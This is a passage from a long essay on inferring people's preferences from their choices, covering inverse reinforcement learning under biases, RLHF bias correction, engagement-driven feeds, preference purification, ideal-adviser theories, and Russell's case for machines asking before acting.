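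Random mistakes can help for a similar reason. If the man with the novel scrolled every evening, an observer would learn only that scrolling ranked above reading. Because he reads on 20% of evenings, the observer can also estimate how far above, provided that β is right.

But the program did very badly when it treated a biased agent as Boltzmann rational. Sometimes it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted agent in a grid went for a small reward nearby because the larger one was beyond its planning horizon. The program inferred that the small reward was nearly as good as the large one, or better. Chan and colleagues found that the program often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong.

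Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined how accurate a model of a person has to be to infer their reward from their behaviour. They first proved a discouraging result for choices along a continuous range, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model's predictions as little as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible.

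This person is very contrived, since the proof changes her behaviour only at the exact actions that the observer happened to record. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that excludes such cases. Roughly, a person's choices must respond smoothly to her rewards, so that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Under this condition (strong log-concavity),

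expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

The model's error is the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the person's real ones in the situations she actually meets. The number c is larger when different rewards would lead to clearly different choices. The guaranteed limit on the error in her inferred reward shrinks in proportion to the model's error. The condition often holds for familiar biases, though the paper includes a simple navigation problem where it fails.

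They tested this on ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. The pilots often crashed before reaching the landing pad because they didn't allow enough for gravity. An observer who assumed they were experts would misjudge where they were trying to land. The estimate of the target steadily improved as the assumed model got closer to how people really flew.

This is encouraging for tasks with a known target, but even when the error is bounded, two options close in value may be ranked in the wrong order. If the scrolling man's b is 0.6 rather than 0.5, reading is worth 2.7 rather than 3.2, and scrolling ranks above it again. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function best fits the behaviour once the observer has the right model of the person. This assumption can fail for people with present bias.

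### What a reversed plan conceals

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a woman who buys a gym membership and then goes home instead of exercising. Buying costs her 1, exercising costs 16, and the later benefits are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward one step away counts for a half and a reward two steps away for a third. The plan to join and exercise is worth

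before buying: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

at the gym: −16 + 30/2 = −1

If she is naive, she buys the membership intending to exercise and then changes her mind.

We can add a second woman, who enjoys owning a membership card but gets nothing from exercise.

| | Buying | Exercising | Later benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Second woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For the second woman, buying is also worth 1 and exercising −1. She also buys and goes home, and if both women make Boltzmann errors, they make them equally often. An observer who knows that both are naive and knows the exact discounting formula still can't tell them apart. Yet at full value, exercising would leave the first woman 14 units better off than going home and the second 1 unit worse off.

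Skalse and Abate prove that under every kind of discounting except ordinary impatience, a person's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about her rewards for IRL to identify the best policy. With ordinary impatience, a woman who knew the facts would not reverse her plan at the gym, so her choice there would show whether exercising was worth it to her. In the example, the observer can't tell how reward is divided between the present and the future, and more data on the same choices wouldn't help him. He would need other evidence, such as what each woman says she intends to do when she joins.

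### Giving less weight to suspect answers

The simplest way to use knowledge of biases in training a chatbot is to trust some human answers less than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by giving each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the person's answer, and then

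β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets about 0.05. At least when training starts, one trusted answer then has more influence than three suspect ones, so a minority can outweigh the majority.

The researchers tested the method on questions designed to elicit biased answers. One describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. One dataset had 205 such questions covering eight biases, and the other had about 29,000 covering 29. The researchers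 generated the preferences themselves instead of using human raters, and marked the biased answer as better three times as often as the correct one.

On the larger dataset, a language model trained in the ordinary way on these labels answered correctly less than 2% of the time. With the adjusted β, it answered correctly 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. On the smaller dataset, it scored 49.2% with the adjusted β and 9 to 10% with ordinary training. That dataset had only 21 test questions, so the improvement over the untrained model could be chance. Even with five biased labels for every correct one, the adjusted version scored 53.5% on the larger dataset.

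The method produced these large gains without a perfect judge, but the judge had to be able to recognise the bias. On the larger dataset, scores rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected most reliably, and by at most 1 point for the four that it detected little better than chance.

The researchers also needed to know which answers were correct. They chose k and θ by checking which values best separated correct answers from biased ones, and on the larger dataset they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was systematically backwards. Probability theory gives the correct answer to the Linda problem, but there is no comparable standard for whether the man should scroll or read. If a language model labelled his scrolling as probably biased, with D at 0.8, and his reading as reliable, his 20% of evenings with a novel would outweigh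 the 80% with his phone. The reward model would then rank reading first because the language model had already labelled scrolling a mistake.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret answers only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. This is a good defence for errors in judging probability, but a weaker one for loss aversion or impatience, where experiments can show that people's choices conflict but not which choice they should have made.

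### People who are still finding out

A film fan who has watched three musicals, two westerns and a thriller may have broad tastes, or she may still be finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares what an observer can learn from two kinds of learner.

The first kind is a "no-regret" learner. Over time, she does almost as well on average as if she had chosen the best option from the start. An observer can find her best option just by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But he can't be sure of learning how much better it is than the others, or how she would rank the rest. For example, she might settle on thrillers and never watch a western again, and he might not learn that she likes westerns almost as much.

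The second kind is a Boltzmann learner. Her estimates of her own rewards converge on the truth, but she keeps making random errors. An observer who knows β can eventually recover her whole reward function, up to an additive constant, by counting her choices. Her errors help him because she still chooses westerns now and then, and how often she does so shows what they are worth to her.

Both results depend on her eventually knowing what she likes, or acting as if she did. That is plausible for films, because she finds out within two hours whether she likes one. It is less plausible for a career or the effects of a phone habit. Even with gym memberships, many people kept paying for months after they stopped going. If someone settles into a mistake, both methods will in time treat it as her preference.

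### Close calls and hidden differences

People also choose badly because they don't look closely enough. Suppose that people split evenly between two chatbot replies. The replies may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few people noticed. The usual formula treats both cases as a tie. Xing separates them by changing the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more often people choose one reply than the other:

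log-odds = η + β × (difference in quality)

Here β is the attention people pay to this particular comparison, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer reply. A reply's quality is how a person would judge it after taking in everything relevant.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when a majority of people get each comparison right. Suppose reply A is better than B, and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, because A's advantages are hard to spot. They prefer B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. A standard reward model, which must give each reply a single score, ranks B above A because B's clear win over C counts for more than A's two narrow wins.

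Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't correct this. Xing proves that choice frequencies alone can't separate quality from attention and defaults, because a suitable default can make any set of quality scores fit the data. Xing's result resembles the impossibility result for planners and rewards, with attention and defaults in place of the planner.

Some evidence suggests that real comparisons don't fit a single scale. Xing analysed about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from anonymous chatbots. The votes contained more circular patterns than chance would produce if each chatbot had one score. The misfit was small, and Xing points out that it could come from pooling different people and questions rather than from uneven attention.

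Xing also suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an experiment where people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times could therefore help distinguish close calls from clear ones. They may be less helpful when an error is well hidden, since someone who never notices it has no reason to hesitate.

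### Two systems in one chooser

Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and call them System 1 and System 2. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, turn this into a formula for choice. With probability α, the deliberate system takes the best available option. Otherwise the automatic system picks at random in proportion to a weight w, which may reflect how familiar or eye-catching an option is:

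P(x) = (1 − α) × w(x) / Σ w(y) + α (if x is the best option available)

They prove that an observer can recover α, the weights and the deliberate ranking from choices between two options and among three. In one of their examples, the option that someone chooses least often is the one she likes best. Suppose a man can read a novel, watch videos, follow the news or play a game, and likes the novel best. When he has the novel and one other option, he reads 40% of the time. When he has the novel and two other options, he reads 31% of the time and picks each of the others 34% of the time. In both cases, he chooses the novel least often.

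The clue is how its share changes. When videos are the only alternative, he reads two-thirds as often as he watches them. When the news is available too, he reads eleven-twelfths as often. Under the Boltzmann formula, a third option never changes the ratio between the first two, so something other than random error must be involved. The model explains the change by setting α at 0.2 and giving the novel a weight of 0.1 and everything else 0.3:

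novel or videos: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.40

novel, videos or news: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.31

Only the automatic system chooses the new option, because the deliberate one always picks the novel. The model also predicts that if all four options are available, he will read the novel 28% of the time and choose each of the other three 24% of the time, making the novel his most frequent choice.

An observer can check that prediction, which makes this model more useful than one that only redescribes the data. But a successful prediction would confirm only that his choices have two components. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula fits someone who sometimes follows a recommended ranking, so the novel may be a critic's favourite rather than his own. The automatic part is also mathematically identical to Boltzmann rationality, so someone could say that it reveals his real tastes, with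 some noise, and that the other fifth of his choices come from a habit of picking up a book. The novel counts as his true preference only because the model defines preference as whatever the deliberate system picks.

### What a feed learns from scrolling

Social media companies use behaviour in this way. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts a user will click on, like, share or keep watching, and show those first. If people were Boltzmann rational with no other biases, this would be a reasonable way to find out what they want.

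Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argued in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that optimising for engagement can fail even for a company that cares only about its users' happiness. In their model, each user has a deliberate system and an automatic one. The deliberate system decides whether a session is worth the time, but some posts trigger the automatic system, which keeps the user scrolling even if the deliberate system would rather stop.

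A simplified version shows what happens. Suppose a woman opens an app for one post that is worth 3 to her, and each further post wastes time worth 0.2. After every post there is a 90% chance that she scrolls on automatically. She sees 10 posts on average and comes out ahead:

3 − 9 × 0.2 = 1.2

A redesign raises the chance to 95%. She now sees 20 posts on average and loses by it:

3 − 19 × 0.2 = −0.8

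Suppose a company redesigns its app, sees that the time a user spends on it has doubled, and concludes that she likes the new design. Then she deletes the app. In a model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, engagement can rise steadily in this way until users suddenly quit. Users in the model can also stay longer because the posts have improved and they are happier for it, so the company can't distinguish the two cases from session length alone.

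Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose that a recommender should sometimes make no suggestion. Their example is a popular restaurant across town, which may be good but not worth the traffic. One of their rules allows a suggestion only if the user will probably gain more from the outing than she loses by travelling there. Another requires the outing to be nearly as good as her best alternative. They test the rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe how satisfied a real traveller would have been if she had ignored the advice. A real recommender would also have to estimate how much she would enjoy the restaurant, and if it did so from her past visits, it could again count habit as enjoyment.

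Researchers can also ask users directly. Smitha Milli and her co-authors tried this with Twitter users in early 2023 and published the results in 2025 as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the posts Twitter's algorithm had picked for each participant and the most recent posts from accounts the participant followed. They then asked about each post, including whether the participant wanted to see posts like it.

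The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents than the chronological one. Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it chose. So the gap between engagement and stated preference was concentrated in political posts.

The researchers also worked out what a feed ranked by these answers would look like. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers by showing people fewer posts from the other side. The answers have their own biases. A participant may say she doesn't want angry posts because she would like to be someone who doesn't read them. A company that ranks by survey answers instead of clicks is still assuming that its data reveal users' values.

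## Who decides which choices were mistakes

A cafeteria sells fruit and cake, and Joe takes whichever comes first on the counter. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler used a case like this in 2003 to argue for libertarian paternalism, arranging people's options so that they choose better while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The cafeteria's director has to put something first. She can't give customers what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on where she puts the food. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should arrange the counter to make the customers better off.

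One of Joe's choices may be a mistake, but it is hard to say which. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. A dietician may say that hunger distorted their judgement. But a worker who will be hungry when the snack arrives could reply that people who have just had lunch forget what hunger is like.

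### Purified preferences

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences a person shows in his behaviour from his true preferences, which he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the right state of mind for a rational choice. Sunstein and Thaler similarly define bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to work out such preferences "preference purification". It appeals to economists because the director can claim to make Joe better off by Joe's own judgement. A parent who rations a two-year-old's chocolate can't claim this, since the child isn't mistaken about enjoying chocolate.

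Purification can be quite mechanical. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments violate expected utility theory. The economists Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 that the doctor fit prospect theory to the answers, then replace the decision weights with the real probabilities and remove the extra weight on losses. This can reverse a choice. For example, a woman whose choices fit Tversky and Kahneman's formulas refuses a coin toss that would win her $150 or lose her $100. Without the factor for loss aversion, the win scores about 82 and the loss about −58, so an agent who followed her purified preferences would accept the bet.

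Infante and colleagues doubt that a person whose choices fit prospect theory has made a mistake. The theory describes her choices as if she misjudged the probabilities, but that doesn't mean she did. If she has just read that the chance of something is 1%, she doesn't believe that it is 5%. Infante and colleagues don't object to a doctor correcting for the supposed misjudgment if he does so only because he needs a consistent model to act on. Similarly, an economist who studies commuting may have to assign one home to a person who has two, but she wouldn't claim to have discovered his true home.

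In their view, purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists. The distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking doesn't give a reason either. The deliberate system evolved later and mainly helps the automatic one when it gets into difficulty, so we can't assume that the deliberate system has its own complete ranking of options.

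To show that better reasoning might not help, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, an IBM supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But suppose these facts don't settle whether health or enjoyment matters more at this lunch. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is in front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. He may then take the cake when it comes first. If so, the director can't use his choice to decide how to arrange the counter.

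If a perfectly rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, but the director couldn't know which ranking he would choose, and it would hardly be Joe's. Leonard Savage did something similar when he corrected his Allais choices. He imagined a third choice, in which he felt surer of his answer, and changed the earlier answer that disagreed with it. This was a reasonable way to make up his mind, but someone who felt surer about a different choice could just as reasonably have changed the other answer.

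Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. He bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. This answers the complaint about psychology but doesn't help the director much, because Joe's attitudes would fit together equally well whether he always preferred the fruit or always preferred the cake.

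The objection also doesn't apply to every mistake. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a household that picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, and we don't have to imagine a perfect reasoner to see it. We can rank tariffs by price without relying on anyone's judgement, but we have no similar way to rank cake and fruit.

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, has argued since 2004 that economists should value people's opportunities instead of trying to satisfy their preferences. On his view, it is good for Joe to be able to get whichever food he turns out to want, even if that changes from day to day. Infante and colleagues add that citizens who know their choices vary with context may still want public officials to respect those choices. This implies that the cafeteria should stock both foods, which is sensible but doesn't tell the director which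 to put first. Opportunity is also an awkward standard for people who pay to have fewer options, like those who gave up money to keep limits on their phones. Sugden could count the chance to buy such a limit as another opportunity, but then the number of options a person has left no longer measures how well he is doing.

### Rankings that no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge people's welfare from their choices without guessing at what lies behind them. They separate the options a person has from the conditions under which he chooses, such as the order of the food on a counter. Then they define a relation P*:

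x P* y if he never chooses y, under any of these conditions, when x is also available

Joe sometimes takes the cake when he could have had the fruit, and sometimes the fruit when he could have had the cake, so neither fruit P* cake nor cake P* fruit holds. The criterion therefore doesn't rank the two. Bernheim and Rangel would respect choice where it gives clear guidance and accept the ambiguity that remains. But if Joe never takes a stale sandwich when either the fruit or the cake is there, both rank above the sandwich, so the director would make him worse off by replacing the fruit with sandwiches.

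The relation also handles circular choices. The woman in the earlier example takes the gym over the pool, the pool over the sofa and the sofa over the gym. Suppose she takes the gym when all three are on offer. She never takes the pool when the gym is available, or the sofa when the pool is, so gym P* pool and pool P* sofa. But she takes the sofa when the only other option is the gym, and the gym when all three are on offer, so neither ranks above the other and there is no cycle. P* can never form a cycle among options that she could face together, because she would have to take one of them, and each would be something she never takes when one of the others is available.

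Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. If the director wants a verdict on the fruit and the cake, she therefore has to discard some of Joe's choices. They suggest discarding those he made without properly taking in what his options were. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who steps in front of a car because he looked only to the left. He didn't want to be run over, and he would have chosen differently if he had noticed the traffic. Similarly, the director can ignore Joe's choice of the fruit if he made it because he never saw the cake behind it, but not if he saw both.

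If a mistake is a choice made without understanding the options, an observer can investigate it by watching where someone looks as he chooses his lunch, or by asking him afterwards what was on the counter. But this criterion can't resolve a conflict between choices he made with full understanding. If he orders fruit the day before and asks for cake at lunch, one observer may trust the earlier choice because temptation was far away, while another may trust the later one because he could judge his appetite better by then. We could ask him in advance which choice should count, but his answer would be another choice made away from the cake, and we would need a reason to give it more weight than his choice at lunch.

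The director also cannot tell which choice was the mistake by counting how often he makes each one, because she could make cake the more frequent choice by putting it first every day for a month.

### Better-informed selves

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed and rational version of Lonnie, would want him to want clear fluids instead.

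Lonnie-Plus advises Lonnie, so he takes Lonnie's weaknesses into account, while SuperReasoner chooses for himself. SuperReasoner could take a large slice of cake and stop after two bites. Joe would eat the whole slice, so his adviser might tell him to leave it on the counter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied a similar idea to a whole population in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted a powerful AI system to act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and had developed further together. In his simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. The system should give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew. On harder questions, Yudkowsky wanted the system to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If half the cafeteria's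 customers would come to favour fruit and half cake, the system should not intervene, although one food would still be at the front of the counter.

The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could be as well informed as an ideal adviser has to be. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside. But someone who has lived in a city can't know how life in a secluded village feels to a person who has never imagined anything else. Sobel considered letting the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before the next and remember them all at the end. He saw no reason to trust the judgement of someone overwhelmed by so many memories. Such an adviser might think of ordinary life as we think of life with severe brain damage, and conclude that his actual self would be better off dead.

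Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the adviser might have no authority over the person he advises. Learning what every possible life is like would change someone's character, so the adviser may care about things that the actual person does not care about. If an adviser with refined tastes tells Joe that he would be happier eating oysters, Joe can fairly ask whether that advice applies to him.

Defenders reply that an idealisation can be useful even if it can't be realised, like the frictionless surface in physics, and that for most purposes the adviser can know much less than everything. Lonnie-Plus needs to know about dehydration and milk, not about village life. Railton's version also avoids part of Rosati's objection, since the adviser says what he wants for Lonnie, given Lonnie's tastes. But an adviser who finds ordinary life unbearable may give terrible advice unless we add that he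 cares about Lonnie's good, and Lonnie's good is what the theory was supposed to explain. Rosati proposed accepting an idealisation only if the actual person, thinking about it under ordinary good conditions, would regard its advice as authoritative. Some supporters of Yudkowsky's idea have discussed replacing the single adviser with a parliament whose members each know one life well. No one member would have to hold incompatible experiences, but someone would have to decide how many votes each life gets.

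*Learning (meta-)preferences*, a forum post on how a machine might learn what people want, gives the actual person more say. It proposes that an influence on someone's choice counts as a bias only if he himself, at some level, endorses calling it one. Joe would probably agree that the position of the cake shouldn't affect his lunch. The post's example is a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. When the waitress tells him there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would want to avoid choosing like that. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake would take a smaller one if somebody removed the largest, and he wouldn't regard this as a bias.

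A rule that condemned every such switch would therefore misjudge the guest, but a machine that took account of what he said could make an exception. Its choice of questions could also steer him towards a particular answer. The post suggests learning from what he did over the past year, which the machine can no longer influence. This protects his answers from manipulation, but it doesn't supply an answer if Joe has none. He can reject the counter's influence and still not know which food he would choose without it.

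### Reasons and roles

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most of them didn't define values and used preferences as a substitute. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from reasons and values as they go along, change them, and sometimes have none. Expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't limit what a person may consistently want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards.

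If the cafeteria takes orders through an app, this proposal makes the designer's job easier because she doesn't have to discover whether Joe really prefers fruit. People who disagree about what Joe should have for lunch can agree that a good assistant describes the food honestly, remembers his nut allergy and doesn't take money from a bakery to recommend its cakes.

But the standards for a role can conflict, and there may be no common measure for weighing them. A good assistant should do what Joe asks and also care about his health, and these standards conflict when he asks for a third slice. Wang describes a more serious case, a simulation of rules for allocating donated livers. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a more equal chance wherever they live, but longer journeys put the organs at risk. The researchers could eliminate any rule that was worse than another in some respect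 and better in none. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers, since no calculation could settle how many deaths a fairer system was worth. A transplant service that knows its role still faces that choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on negotiation because it can produce a decision without a common measure. But an agreed standard may suit most people and still fail a particular patient or customer.

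Another proposal is to record why people want things. A list of choices looks the same whether a woman puts her career before her relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, therefore call for "thick" models of value, which represent people's reasons and how their values support one another. Such a model might record that Joe eats fruit because he wants to stay fit enough to play with his children, and cake because a colleague has a birthday. Neither reason involves where the cake sits on the counter, so the model could justifiably ignore its position and predict that he will take cake mainly on colleagues' birthdays.

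Edelman and colleagues make a good point that the purifiers have to decide what counts as full information or as an irrelevant condition, and can't get the answer from preferences. But the approach they propose needs the same kind of judgement, because they want to distinguish values most people would recognise as legitimate, such as love and responsibility, from fads and addictions. An unusual but sincere value could fail that test. They also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

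Reasons can help a machine fill gaps in what it has observed. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. Nobody has to watch him run away from one, because a scorpion threatens his health and he almost certainly values that. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. In a simple version, let Joe's enjoyment of a daily fruit salad be worth 1, let good health be worth 100, and suppose he thinks the salad raises his chance of good health by 3 percentage points:

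V(salad) = 1 + 100 × 0.03 = 4

Suppose Joe values his enjoyment of cake at 3 and thinks cake makes no difference to his health. He should prefer the salad if he believes its health benefits bring its value above 3. But if the salad comes in syrup and does him no good, it is worth only 1, and by his own values he should have the cake. The machine can establish his mistake by checking the recipe. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the machine should act on what a person wants or on what he would want with accurate beliefs. The calculation also doesn't help if Joe has his facts right but can't say how much enjoyment a little extra health is worth.

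After a year of seeing fruit first, Joe may have come to like it enough to take it even from the back of the counter. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems inevitably shape preferences in this way, and that designers should regulate the change instead of aiming at a fixed target. They want people's values to develop coherently, on the basis of accurate beliefs and without manipulation, in ways that people endorse on reflection and that leave them more capable of acting for themselves. These conditions would rule out a feed that made someone anxious in order to keep him scrolling. They are less help in deciding whether the cafeteria should put fruit or cake first. After a year of cake first, Joe might love cake and be glad that he does, just as Paul's prospective mother will be glad of her choice either way.

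### Asking first

Stuart Russell, who helped to invent IRL, defends preferences as the target in *Human Compatible* (2019), but he wants machines to be uncertain about what those preferences are. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask people what they want and to let them stop it, as Russell and his colleagues showed with a simple model in 2017.

Suppose an app could change Joe's standing order from cake to fruit. It estimates a 60% chance that this would be worth 4 to him and a 40% chance that it would cost him 5. If it makes the change without asking, he gains on average

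0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4

If it asks, and Joe knows what is good for him, he will agree only when he gains, so the average is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If he gives the wrong answer with probability e, it is

2.4 × (1 − e) − 2 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

Asking is better than acting alone as long as he is wrong less than about 45% of the time.

This is a strong argument for asking, because it holds even if people make many mistakes. But the machine needs an estimate of e, and it can't count Joe's wrong answers without already knowing the right ones. *Learning (meta-)preferences* makes a related objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design by Russell's group in which the machine assumes that the person knows her own reward function. If what she says conflicts with what she does, the machine could take either as the truth. Her answer may also depend on whether the app asks "Fruit or cake?" or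 "Cake or fruit?"

Deferring has a practical advantage even so. If the app has asked Joe and he regrets the result, he can change the order back.

### Evidence that a standard is wrong

We can compare all these standards by asking what evidence would show that they had misjudged Joe.

| Standard | Evidence of a misjudgement |
|---|---|
| Purified preferences | A false belief or lapse of attention that the director overlooked |
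| Opportunity | An option he wanted and couldn't get |
| Uncontradicted choices | A situation in which he knowingly chooses the other way |
| An ideal adviser | Only indirect signs, such as how he feels after taking the advice |
| His own view of his biases | His rejecting that view later, without prompting |
| Standards for a role | A breach of the standard, or harm that its authors hadn't foreseen |
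| Thick values and inferred values | His rejecting the reasons in the model, or failing to act as they predict |
| Limits on how preferences change | A hidden influence that he objects to once he knows about it |
| Asking and deferring | A correction from him |

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is the easiest to refute, since one informed choice is enough to overturn a ranking, but it leaves many options unranked. An ideal adviser could rank any two lives, but nobody can consult one. Railton thought people often discover their interests by trying things, and Lonnie may feel better after drinking clear fluids. That test works when the person already wants to feel better. But if an adviser recommends a life that Joe would have to become a different person to enjoy, neither his present reluctance nor his later satisfaction is a fair test of the advice.

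Joe's own corrections are easier to get, but they can mislead too. The people who defended photographs they hadn't chosen might have accepted a false account of their reasons just as readily. If Joe never complains about the app, he may be content, or he may have stopped noticing what it does.

Most of the evidence in the table concerns facts the director can look into, such as what Joe saw, what he believed or how he felt afterwards. She may find that he knows about the cake and the sugar in it, regrets neither choice and still takes whatever comes first. She then has no evidence that either choice was a mistake, and Joe may have no hidden preference for her to discover. She still has to put something first. If she puts the fruit first because it is healthier, she should give that as her reason and not claim that Joe secretly wanted it.

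## Telling a population what is good for it

The cafeteria's director could also leave the food where it is and put up a notice saying that fruit is healthier than cake. Governments do the same for whole populations with exercise leaflets, warnings on cigarette packets and lessons about drugs. For such a notice to improve what people eat, five things have to be true:

1. There is a fact about what is good for these people.
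2. The adviser knows it.
3. They believe the adviser.
4. The belief changes what they want.
5. The change in what they want changes what they do.

The losses at each step multiply. If each of the five premises held for four in five customers, independently of the others, the notice would improve lunch for about a third of them (0.8⁵). Customers who trust a director with mistaken ideas about nutrition may also end up eating worse.

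### Who knows what is good for a person

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an ordinary person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about her own feelings and circumstances. A government has to rely on general rules. These may be wrong, and even when they are right, officials may misapply them to a particular person. Fruit may be the better lunch for most customers, but a notice recommending it also reaches a woman who is recovering from an illness and needs to gain weight. On this view, there are facts about what is good for people, but they vary from person to person, and each person usually knows her own case best.

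Mill thought that others may give a person advice, and even press it on him, as long as he makes the final decision. He also allowed force when a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. An official may then pull him back without violating his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". The man doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe, and the official can safely assume that he wants to stay out of the water. But if the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought the official should warn him and then let him cross, since only the man can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk.

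The philosopher Sarah Conly replies in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people are often bad judges of how to get what they want. She uses evidence of their errors to defend coercive paternalism, under which the government sometimes removes an option altogether, and her main example is cigarettes. She would allow a ban only if it serves people's own long-term aims, works, does more good than harm and is the most efficient way to achieve its goal. Nudges change how options are presented but leave people free to choose any of them, and she prefers such bans because many people will keep smoking despite being nudged.

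Conly's evidence weakens Mill's claim that people know best, but it doesn't show that officials know better. Even experts on behaviour can predict it badly. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares behavioural scientists' forecasts with the results of experiments. In one study, they expected the average nudge to add 2.5 gym visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. Assuming that the nudges did nothing would have been more accurate. In another set of trials, they expected nudges to raise the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 4.98 percentage points, but the actual rise was 1.61.

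These experts were predicting what people would do, not judging what was good for them. Conly can also reply that an official doesn't need to know a particular smoker to know that smoking shortens lives. This reply works well for cigarettes, because most smokers want to live longer and many say they want to quit. It is weaker for cake, because a slightly longer life may not be worth the lost enjoyment. Like Sunstein and Thaler, Conly wants to make people better off by their own standards, so she has to find out what those standards are.

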